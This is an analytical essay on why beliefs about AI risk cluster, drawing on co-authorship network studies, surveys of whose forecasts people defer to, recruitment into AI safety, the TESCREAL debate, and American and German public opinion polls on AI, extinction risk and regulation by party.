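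The concerned group may prefer theoretical arguments only when the subject is AI. One reader of the institute's summary suggested that this group has to rely on such arguments because it is predicting something without precedent, whereas a sceptic can point out that nothing like it has happened before. Another thought it would be special pleading to trust long arguments only when they are about AI. Researchers could test this by giving both groups similar arguments about subjects on which neither has a position. If the concerned participants were still more easily convinced, a shared way of reasoning could explain part of their bundle of beliefs. If they were as doubtful as the sceptics, something else would have to explain their trust in the arguments about AI, and an obvious candidate would be the influence of the people they heard them from.

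## Collaboration, deference and recruitment in AI research communities

If people who work on AI risk learned their views from one another, we would expect them to work mostly with people who share their views, trust the same few forecasters and change their minds after joining the field. There is some evidence about who they write papers with and whose forecasts they trust, but very little about how their views change.

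### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They began with 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove any that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

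A paper's score was the number of safety keywords it matched, divided by the total number of safety and ethics keywords it matched. For example, a paper that matched "jailbreaking" and "reward hacking" but no ethics keyword scored 1 and counted as pure safety. If it also matched the ethics keyword "hate speech", its score fell to 2/3 and it counted as mixed. A score of 0 meant pure ethics. Each author got a similar score based on all their papers. The network contained the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked any two who had written a paper together.

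Two results stand out. Of all the links, 83.1% joined authors on the same side. Roytburg and Miller also looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and found that 88.1% of these chains passed through the best-connected 5% of authors, about 230 people. (Their abstract attributes more than 85% of the connections to 5% of papers, but the results concern authors.)

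The 88.1% figure is weak evidence about safety and ethics, because a few well-connected authors carry most of the chains however authors are labelled. When Roytburg and Miller kept the network unchanged and assigned the labels at random, the top 5% of authors still carried 86.4% of the chains. The difference from 88.1% is statistically significant but small.

The 83.1% figure is harder to interpret because many authors were mixed. The percentages for safety authors, ethics authors and the whole network exactly fit a network in which every author has one of two labels, so Roytburg and Miller apparently assigned the mixed authors to a side. If so, 47% of links joined two safety authors, 36% joined two ethics authors and 17% crossed between the sides. If people had chosen co-authors regardless of side, about 51% of links would have joined authors on the same side.

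But the method makes some agreement inevitable, because a joint paper helps determine each co-author's label. Suppose authors choose their topics and co-authors at random. Each writes two papers, half of all papers are about safety and half about ethics, and a separate coin toss assigns a side to each author who has written one of each. An author of a safety paper then has a 75% chance of being labelled safety. Two co-authors of that paper have a 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, chance of being on the same side, even though nobody prefers either side. If they wrote both their papers together, the chance rises to 75%.

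Roytburg and Miller shuffled the finished labels at random, but that doesn't correct for this problem. They would have had to shuffle the topics among the papers and then relabel the authors. The problem is most obvious with a pure safety author and a pure ethics author, who can never have written a paper together because the paper would have matched at least one keyword and made one of them mixed.

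Of the authors in the network, 27% were pure safety, 22% were pure ethics and 51% were mixed, meaning they had used terms from both lists. If they had all written exactly two papers and picked their topics at random, about 59% would have been mixed, and the share would have been higher if they had written more. Authors therefore do specialise. Since a single keyword is enough to make someone mixed, probably fewer than half have done serious work on both subjects.

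The ethics authors were not a close-knit group either. Roytburg and Miller counted how many pairs of authors were within five links of each other. The share was 16.9% for safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. It was 23.6% for pairs of safety authors and 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, so by this measure ethics authors were slightly further from each other than from safety authors.

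### Topics and beliefs

Some of the sorting is probably real, since 83.1% is well above both 51% and 62.5%. However, it is sorting by subject, which may not match what researchers believe about extinction risk. The safety keywords include "interpretability", "AI robustness" and "human feedback", and the ethics keywords include "AI governance" and "deepfakes". Someone who protects image classifiers from misleading inputs may therefore count as a safety researcher even if they dismiss extinction risk, while someone who studies AI regulation because they fear extinction may count as an ethics researcher.

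People who work on different subjects also have practical reasons not to write together. Testing whether a language model deceives its users takes different skills from interviewing people rejected by hiring software. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers between the communities are more social and institutional than intellectual, but co-authorship alone can't show this. A useful comparison would be how often researchers in two other neighbouring specialities, such as translation and speech recognition, write papers together.

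The conference data also miss much of the AI safety community, because Roytburg and Miller's dataset leaves out preprints and the online forums where many safety researchers publish. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers who worry about existential risk as having built their own intellectual ecosystem, free of some of academia's burdens but perhaps also lacking some of its strengths. The people most likely to hold the whole bundle of beliefs may therefore be underrepresented in the network.

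Even if co-authors turned out to share beliefs about AI risk, a snapshot of the network couldn't show whether they agreed before they met, for the reasons Shalizi and Thomas give.

### Whose forecasts people trust

Some people in the AI safety community have said directly whose views they adopt. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* observed that most people lack the time to form their own views about when powerful AI will arrive. It asked readers to say whose forecasts they relied on and to take a survey. In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites popular with effective altruists and AI safety researchers, named the people or sources they deferred to most, second-most and third-most.

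Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky came next, each with about twice as many mentions as anyone further down the list. Giving more weight to first choices hardly changed the results. The organisers also tried counting Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky as one cluster, because their views rested on similar assumptions.

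So a handful of people had a good deal of influence over this community's beliefs about arrival dates. The survey may understate that influence, because forum users admire people who have worked out their own view, which gives respondents a reason to name themselves. One reader of the results suspected that some of the less popular names deferred to the more popular ones. Another admitted to being swayed by Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates even on questions where the reader had seemed to be thinking independently.

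On the other hand, the respondents volunteered after seeing a post about deference, so they may have been unusually aware of their own deference. The survey didn't measure how much weight they gave each person, and someone who listed Cotra third may hardly have relied on Cotra. They also answered shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. People have since been able to check the forecasters against several years of rapid progress, and may have changed whom they trust or stopped deferring.

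Deference would link unrelated beliefs if people followed one authority on everything, like the followers in Hedden's model. Someone who trusts Cotra on arrival dates and a philosopher of mind on AI welfare could instead end up with any combination of views. The 2022 survey asked only about arrival dates, so it doesn't show which kind of deference is more common.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, who dissented from the field's standard views more than the interviewer had anticipated. This counts against the idea that everyone in the field has absorbed one set of opinions. But the interviewer had asked them to answer from their own picture of the world and avoid deferring to others, which may have brought out disagreements that rarely surface at work. Newcomers' views could also be much more uniform, since experts are the people others defer to.

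### How people join

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that the AI safety community recruits members and produces knowledge by methods that reinforce each other. They examine four of these methods: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

They illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student who wants to think about the ethics of AI and looks for like-minded people. The student joins a university group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows debates on the forums and decides to work on risks from AI. After graduating, the student builds language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading safety research on the same forums. In this story, the friends, arguments and career prospects all come at about the same time, so even the student might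 struggle to say which mattered most.

Money was also a factor. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave large sums to the community. In the discussion *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed said that some of this money paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching, and that they saw it as an ordinary grant and did not look into the movement behind it. FTX then went bankrupt and the fund dissolved, but Ahmed and colleagues found that the community was "still going strong". This is slight evidence that the fund's money had not been sustaining people's beliefs, though other donors remained.

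Ahmed also recalled meeting people in clothes with effective altruist logos who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. They fit neither explanation neatly, because they had joined or stayed for social reasons, as the social explanation would suggest, but had not adopted the whole bundle.

The community's ideas also reach people who never join it. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that philanthropic funding places journalists in major newsrooms, and that some of these journalists already hold AI safety views. Ahmed also estimates that about a fifth of the people on *Time*'s recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from AI safety. If people learn about AI from such sources, the fact that they hold the same bundle of beliefs would not show that they had reasoned their way to it.

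Ahmed and colleagues show that a newcomer to AI safety can get career advice, research, forecasts and friends from an overlapping group of people. Social influence could be strong in such a setting. They deliberately describe only one community, so their study can't show that AI safety is unusual, and physicists, for example, also have mentors, prizes and favourite websites.

The few figures on recruitment mostly cover jobs and applications. Among people who took an AI alignment course in 2022, the share working on AI safety rose from 5% before the course to 37% afterwards, according to a June 2024 post listed on LessWrong's *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding* page. But they had chosen to take the course, and many may already have wanted such a job. Applications to MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, have grown about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer.

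That growth creates an opportunity to measure how a programme changes people's views. A programme with many more applicants than places has to reject some who are almost as good as those it accepts. If it surveyed all applicants' beliefs when they applied and again a year later, researchers could compare those who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. The two groups should start with similar views, so a later difference would probably be due to the programme. If the accepted applicants' views also changed on a subject the programme doesn't teach, their colleagues would be the most likely cause.

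### Who recruits, and who leaves

Recruiters may make members more alike. *Now what? Why field builders need more skin in the game* describes the argument that someone can multiply their impact by bringing "two other people like me" into AI safety, and compares it to a pyramid scheme. A recruiter who takes this literally will look for people who share their education, tastes and habits of thought. Those people may hold similar views on many questions without having influenced one another.

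Departures also affect how common a belief is within an organisation. In a hypothetical organisation with 100 fellows, half expect AI to cause a catastrophe. If a fifth of the remaining doubters leave each year and everyone else stays, the share who expect a catastrophe will rise from 50% to 66% in three years without anyone changing their mind. A survey of only the current fellows would make it look as though the organisation had persuaded people.

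Selection into a group can also hide a link between beliefs or create a false one in the opposite direction. Suppose that 10% of students expect an AI catastrophe, 10% care enormously about people in the distant future, and the two views are unrelated. If everyone with at least one of these views joins an AI safety group, only 10% of the members who care about the distant future will expect a catastrophe, since caring about the distant future was enough for them to join. All the other members will expect one, so the two views will look opposed within the group. Real recruitment is less strict, but because of this effect, a weak correlation among members doesn't show that the beliefs are unconnected. Nor can we conclude from a strong correlation among the public that joining caused it.

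### A bundle with a shared history

The best-known claim that certain beliefs about AI form a bundle comes from two critics of AI safety. Gebru and Torres argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that a family of futurist ideologies motivates much of the effort to build AGI, and that the family has its roots in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the 20th century. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist and a prominent figure in AI ethics. Émile Torres is a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement they criticise. Their acronym stands for:

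- transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings
- extropianism, the original name of the organised transhumanist movement
- singularitarianism, which expects technological progress to accelerate beyond human understanding
- cosmism, which looks forward to humans merging with technology and spreading through space
- rationalism, the community around LessWrong that tries to improve people's reasoning
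- effective altruism
- longtermism, which holds that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics

In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023), Torres gave reasons for treating these ideologies as one bundle. They appeared one after another from the late 1980s, and later ones grew out of earlier ones. Many of the same people shaped several of them. Yudkowsky and Bostrom, for example, were both in the early extropian movement, and Yudkowsky later founded LessWrong. The communities have always overlapped, and they share a hope that advanced technology will bring abundance, immortality and a civilisation of trillions among the stars.

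This history fits the social explanation, since the ideas spread together among people who knew each other. But some of the ideas also support one another. Bostrom has estimated that the future could contain at least 10⁵⁸ digital people. Anyone who accepts that estimate, and thinks such lives would count as much as ours, has a reason to regard extinction as far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Someone who also thinks superhuman AI is possible has a reason to prioritize AI safety. People could have met on the same mailing lists because they found this reasoning convincing.

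The TESCREAL bundle can't by itself explain why people disagree about AI risk, because Torres puts both sides in it. Yudkowsky thinks that AI built in anything like current circumstances would kill everyone. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks this is very unlikely and that developing AI is a moral obligation. They share many background beliefs but differ on whether people could control a superhuman AI. Similarly, Ruth and Iain differed only on whether AI would have goals.

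Truthdig's article also leaves unclear how much of the bundle a person has to accept. It first uses "TESCREAList" for someone who endorses most or all of the ideologies, and later for anyone "linked to more than one". By the second definition, a person connected with two of them qualifies even if they reject the other five. Torres's examples are famous people, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Such a list can show that the movements had leaders in common, but showing that ordinary members hold the beliefs together would take a survey. In the discussion Hendrix published, Torres accepted that many employees of AI companies either reject these visions or don't know how close they are to them.

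Brennan (2024), in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, objects that Torres treats people who accept one TESCREAL idea as if they accepted all the rest. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen argue from common assumptions, such as that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon become very strange. But Republicans and Democrats share assumptions too, and a medieval peasant might mainly notice how much they agree about voting and free speech.

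Brennan describes how members pick and choose among beliefs. They talk about "getting off the crazy train", meaning that they refuse to follow a line of argument past a certain point. Some take AI risk seriously but deny that a larger population of worse-off people could be better than a smaller population of better-off people. Others work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets. According to Brennan, everyone becomes uncomfortable when asked how they decided where to stop. Members who had copied a complete package of beliefs would probably all stop at the same point, while members who had reasoned carefully from one belief to the next should be able to explain why they stopped.

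For Brennan, the main disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it whether or not they are a longtermist. A longtermist who didn't think so would worry more about other threats, including climate change. Longtermism makes extinction matter more, but it gives no reason to think it is more likely. If longtermists gave higher estimates of the risk than other people who knew the subject equally well, the difference would be puzzling. Social influence could have caused it, but longtermists might also have looked harder for dangers because they cared more about avoiding them.

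Both sides have a stake in this argument. Asterisk, the magazine that published Brennan's reply, has received a grant from Open Philanthropy, which also funds work on AI risk. Torres is a former member who came to see longtermism as deeply harmful.

Torres's history is one of the few detailed accounts of someone whose views changed more than once. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres told Sirius that they first encountered transhumanism in the mid-2000s, were very critical of it and published a critique. Torres then worked on AI safety inside the movement for years before turning to AI ethics and social justice. Torres can't have joined simply because of initial agreement with transhumanism. But each change of mind brought new arguments and new colleagues, so this case doesn't separate the effects of reasoning from those of social influence either.

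### If the arguments came first

A community with its own forums, funders and trusted experts could still hold its beliefs for good reasons. Doctors train together, read the same journals and defer to specialists, but they agree that vaccines work mainly because the evidence is strong. People who study AI safety have read material that most AI experts in Field's survey did not know. If that material contains strong evidence, we would expect its readers to agree with each other and to disagree with people who haven't read it.

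Deference may concentrate on a few people because their arguments are good, which could explain Cotra's popularity in 2022. But the people who deferred to Cotra add little independent support for Cotra's predicted dates.

Agreement among specialists is also weaker evidence when people choose the speciality because of what they already believe. Most theologians believe in God, but many already did before they studied theology. Medicine has less of this problem, because few students choose it for their views on vaccines, and because clinical trials can expose doctors' errors. Nothing comparable has yet tested AI safety researchers' estimates of extinction risk.

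People may also look for a community because an argument has already convinced them. Most of the writing on the forums is public, and so is *Superintelligence*. The student described by Ahmed and colleagues joined a group and then read the book, but another student might find the book in a library, become worried and then search for a group. A year later the two could have the same friends, job and beliefs, and a researcher could not tell from a co-authorship network or a survey of whom they trust which student had read the book before joining a group.

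## Public opinion on AI as a comparison

Most people don't belong to any AI camp. If people reason from one belief in a bundle to the others, some of the same combinations should appear among the general public too, at least weakly. Polls allow this comparison for only part of the bundle, because pollsters mostly ask about danger, jobs and regulation, and seldom about when powerful AI will arrive or whether it could have wellbeing.

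### Extinction and present harms

The share of Americans who fear extinction from AI depends heavily on the question, since someone can be concerned about an outcome they think is unlikely. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In a Politico poll the same month, described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. But when The Argument (2026) polled 3,008 registered voters around the start of June, only 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

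These percentages don't show whether the people who fear extinction also worry about present harms. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. The share who gave both worried answers could be from 26% to 53%, and would be about 39% if they were unrelated.

Worries about different present harms do go together. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, an American survey from 2025, combined eight of them into one scale, including losing a job to AI and AI-generated phone calls that trick people into giving away personal information. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) gives the scale's Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer a set of questions, as 0.87. If the average correlation between *k* questions is *r*, and the answers are about equally spread out, then

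α = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

An alpha of 0.87 across eight questions implies an average correlation of about 0.46 between questions. That is far higher than the correlations between political topics in Coppock and Green's online samples, though those topics had less in common.

A German survey comes closer to linking worry about present harms with worry about catastrophe. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people from June 2023. About 70% agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable. Of those who strongly agreed that AI would spread more misinformation, 56% also strongly agreed that they feared losing control of it, compared with 19% of those who strongly disagreed about misinformation. The paper gives no correlation coefficient, but its tables imply one of about 0.33 when the answers are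 scored from 1 to 4.

The underlying link may be stronger, because random error in people's answers weakens correlations. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) questioned 1,241 Americans twice, about four months apart. Their first and second answers correlated at 0.64 on AI's expected impact on the country and at 0.55 on new data centres in their area. If each of the German questions had a similar reliability of 0.6, the correlation without the error would be about 0.33/0.6, or 0.55. This probably overcorrects, because some of the Americans will have changed their minds between the two surveys.

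The public's worries about losing control of AI and about its present harms rise together, as they did in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. This fits the coherence explanation if people reason that a powerful AI could do both kinds of damage. But a general dislike of AI could produce the same correlation, and people who worry that AI will become uncontrollable may not expect it to kill everyone.

### A map of German attitudes

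Cremaschi and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian network to the survey, to look beyond pairs of questions. The network describes the whole sample, whereas in Freeborn's model it represents how one person thinks several claims are related. An arrow means that two answers still go together after accounting for certain others. A computer searched for the arrows that best fitted the data, with a penalty for complexity, and repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the data. The researchers did not allow arrows from attitudes to vote or demographics, so the network could not have shown that fear of AI changes how people vote.

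The network connects fear of losing control directly to four other answers: whether AI will make everyday life easier, whether it will spread misinformation, whether its output will become indistinguishable from human work, and whether the European Union's planned AI rules are strict enough. The link to misinformation matters most here because it remained even among people who gave the same answer about everyday life. General optimism about AI therefore doesn't seem to be the only reason the two fears go together, though a single question is a crude measure of optimism.

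Americans also seem to judge AI's effects separately to some extent. In the Annenberg surveys, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, but only 12% expected one on jobs and 6% on privacy.

Voting intention had almost no connection with fear of losing control. It did predict support for legal requirements on AI, which 94% of left-wing voters and 88% of right-wing voters favoured. Cremaschi and colleagues report that voting intention explains 13.4% of the variance in this support, but that figure looks like an error, because applying their formula to their probability tables gives at most about 3%.

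### From fear to policy

Fear of losing control was a weak predictor of whether Germans wanted legal requirements. Of those who strongly agreed that they feared it, 48% thought the European rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. Support for legal requirements was 93% among people who thought the rules were not strict enough and 73% among those who found them too strict. Combining these figures gives support of about 91% among the most fearful and 88% among the least. The difference is small partly because nearly everyone supported some legal requirements.

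People who believe AI poses a risk disagree about a pause, which is a more demanding policy. In the Politico poll, 48% said that AI is "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue because of the benefits. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, at least 15% of all respondents saw such a risk but did not choose a pause.

Belief in the risk is also unlikely to explain the whole difference between the parties in support for a pause. In the poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. A pause was supported by 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters, a gap of 14 points. The gap would have been only 10 points if everyone who saw the risk had wanted a pause and nobody else had.

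The real link must be weaker than that. Suppose that 60% of people who saw "at least a moderate risk" wanted a pause and 28% of the rest did, which would produce the poll's total of 48%. The difference in belief would then account for only about 3 of the 14 points. This calculation is rough because the margins of error are larger for each party than for the whole sample, and because the group who saw a risk ranges from the mildly worried to the 17% who were "almost certain".

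Fear of China may explain some of the remainder. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's finding that respondents split over whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries. Many people, particularly Trump voters, wanted to keep the lead. They could have reasoned their way to this view, since whether to slow down depends on what rivals would do as well as on the danger. But Trump has made the same argument, so voters could also have taken it from him.

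Caution is much more popular when a question doesn't mention falling behind. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Respondents to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Someone could consistently support safety standards, prefer a slowdown to a halt, and oppose any slowdown that let China take the lead.

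It is harder to explain why believing extinction is likely has so little effect on people's priorities. In The Argument's poll, 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI. That leaves about 2% who did both. Roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely therefore named AI, compared with about 5% of everyone else, and rounding could account for the difference. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a message test with 1,063 people, similarly found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children had the most.

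People in the AI safety community who think extinction is likely usually treat preventing it as a priority. They may have thought harder about what the belief implies, or they may have learned from colleagues that it calls for action. Recruitment would also produce this pattern, because a person who expects extinction but cares more about grocery prices has little reason to join.

### How far the parties differ

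Party is a useful test of social influence because Americans had strong party loyalties long before they had opinions about AI. The party gap varies widely between questions.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly. Most Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers. They disagreed more about limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries, which divided the parties before AI became prominent. In the same month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a wide gap over whether AI's risks are "very serious". *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, asked about both safety and the president.

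| Answer (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 41% | 36% | 5 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Prioritises safety over innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 | *Trump and AI* |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 70%* | 60%* | 10 | The Express Tribune |
| Development should pause | 58%* | 44%* | 14 | The Express Tribune |
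| AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 | YouGov |
| Disapproves of Trump's handling of AI policy | 86% | 18% | 68 | *Trump and AI* |

*Harris and Trump voters in 2024.

The gap is generally wider on questions about what the government has done or should do. YouGov's result is an exception, since its question concerns only risk. This may be because the result counts only the most worried answer. However, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the Politico poll found equal shares of Harris and Trump voters who were "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity.

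Many Republicans haven't adopted what they take to be Trump's position. In the *Trump and AI* poll, 73% of them prioritised safety and 42% thought Trump prioritised innovation, so at least 15% must have given both answers. Also, 42% weren't sure whether they approved of his AI policy, an unusual level of doubt about a party leader. In a release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the political scientist Matt Levendusky called the relative lack of party polarisation over AI "particularly striking", because the parties disagree about almost everything else.

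### A gap that changed direction

Conservatives used to be more worried about AI than liberals. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported this from several studies, the first with 400 people recruited online. Pew polls also found Republicans more concerned than Democrats for several years, until the parties were level in 2025. In most of the 2026 polls, Democrats are more worried.

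If a conservative temperament led people to distrust AI, for example through a dislike of rapid change, the gap shouldn't have reversed so quickly. A reversal is easier to explain if people take their views from their party, since parties can change sides. In Macy and colleagues' experiment, the side a party took varied from one "world" to another. But AI also changed between 2021 and 2026, and so did the government in charge of regulating it.

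Trust shows the same reversal more clearly. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) measured people's confidence in the US government "to regulate use of AI effectively". Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, so both groups could have been reasoning sensibly about who would be doing the regulating.

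That explanation works less well for companies, whose owners did not change with the election. In 2024, about 60% of each party had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, the figure was 53% for Republicans and 65% for Democrats. Axios reports a similar change in its poll with Harris on corporate reputations, where OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

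Republicans' and Democrats' views of Anthropic differed by only 1 point in 2026. Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. This suggests that people were responding to each company's relationship with the president, because Republicans who had simply become fonder of AI should have favoured Anthropic too. Democrats and Republicans could also have judged the companies' conduct by different standards. Opinions of AI companies are also a poor guide to beliefs about extinction risk from AI.

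### The study behind the predicted party divide

News reports of a coming party divide over AI come from a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues asked whom people expect AI to help or harm, including how it would affect prices and product quality and whether it would replace workers or help them do their jobs.

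They then used latent class analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden groups that could account for the patterns in people's answers. The method assumes that answers are unrelated within each group, so that

P(answers) = Σ_c π_c × P(answer 1 | c) × P(answer 2 | c) × …,

where π_c is the share of people in group *c*. Suppose that there are two equal groups, and that 80% of one and 20% of the other expect AI to replace workers. If the same percentages expect it to harm consumers, the two answers will correlate at 0.36 in the whole population and not at all within either group.

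Borwein and colleagues found four types of belief about AI. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) contrasts people who see AI as a benefit to workers and consumers with those who see it as a threat to both. Those who felt threatened preferred policies that delay job losses, while the optimists preferred helping workers adapt. These beliefs already divided voters along party lines.

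People who see AI as a threat to workers also tend to see it as a threat to consumers, which is surprising because firms often replace workers to cut costs, and lower costs tend to reduce prices. Someone who expects AI to take many jobs therefore has some reason to expect cheaper goods. Expecting both harms suggests a general view of AI as good or bad, although people might also think that firms will keep the savings or sell worse products.

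The method can't show where the types came from. People with similar answers could have reasoned from the same premise, shared a distrust of large companies, or listened to the same politicians. Dolan writes that voters tend to adopt their leaders' views when they apply old political frameworks to new technology, but a single survey can't establish that. The questions also concerned the economy, and a party divide over jobs and prices would not imply a divide over the risk of extinction.

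### Party cues, events, jobs and education

Differences in education and work explain much less of the party gap in beliefs about AI than of the gap in AI use. Using the Gallup Workforce Panel, Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, found that 30.1% of Democrats used AI frequently at work in early 2026, compared with 25% of Republicans. The difference became insignificant when they controlled for education, and it reversed when they also controlled for occupation and industry. But in the same quarter, a 4.2-point party gap had appeared in how likely people thought they were to lose their jobs to AI. No such gap had been detectable through 2025. Education and occupation change too slowly to be a likely cause of such a sudden gap. Something recent, such as news or party cues, is more plausible.

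The Annenberg survey from June and July suggests that different causes affect different beliefs.

| Groups compared | Gap in expecting a negative impact | Gap in saying government has done too little |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | 5 points | 22 points |
| People aged 18–29 and people aged 65 or over | 17 points | 4 points |
| People who never use AI and heavy users | 25 points | 8 points |

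Age and experience with AI matter more than party for expectations about its impact, but party matters more for views on regulation. Similarly, in the German survey, people's vote was related to their support for legal requirements but not to their fear of losing control. So people may form their view of AI mostly from what they see and hear of it, then rely more on their politics when deciding what the government should do. People's views could also affect their experience, since those who dislike AI have a reason to avoid it.

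Events can shift opinion in both parties at once. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition to new local data centres rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Party cues would explain this only if leaders on both sides had turned against data centres at about the same time. Yet the share of people who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country fell only slightly, from 42% to 39%. As in Coppock and Green's experiments, one attitude changed a lot without a matching change in a related one. That isn't strong evidence against coherence, because a person can object to a nearby data centre without changing their mind about AI.

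The September 2026 polls followed a burst of news about extinction. Landymore reports that an Anthropic researcher had just resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", and that Dario Amodei had called on AI companies to slow down together, with support from Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Trump opposed a slowdown, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Republicans therefore heard their party's leader disagree with the industry's leaders, and a majority of them still said that AI was developing too fast. We can't tell whether Trump's cue was weak or events outweighed it without a survey of the same people from just before the news.

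Magistro has planned a study that could help. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes four surveys over 18 months, with 2,000 people in each. If cues are the main cause, a party's voters should follow when its leader changes position between surveys. Bad news about jobs, however, should affect people in occupations exposed to AI whichever party they support. The surveys would be most informative if the same people answered each one, because researchers could then see whether someone who changed their mind about job losses also changed their mind about prices.
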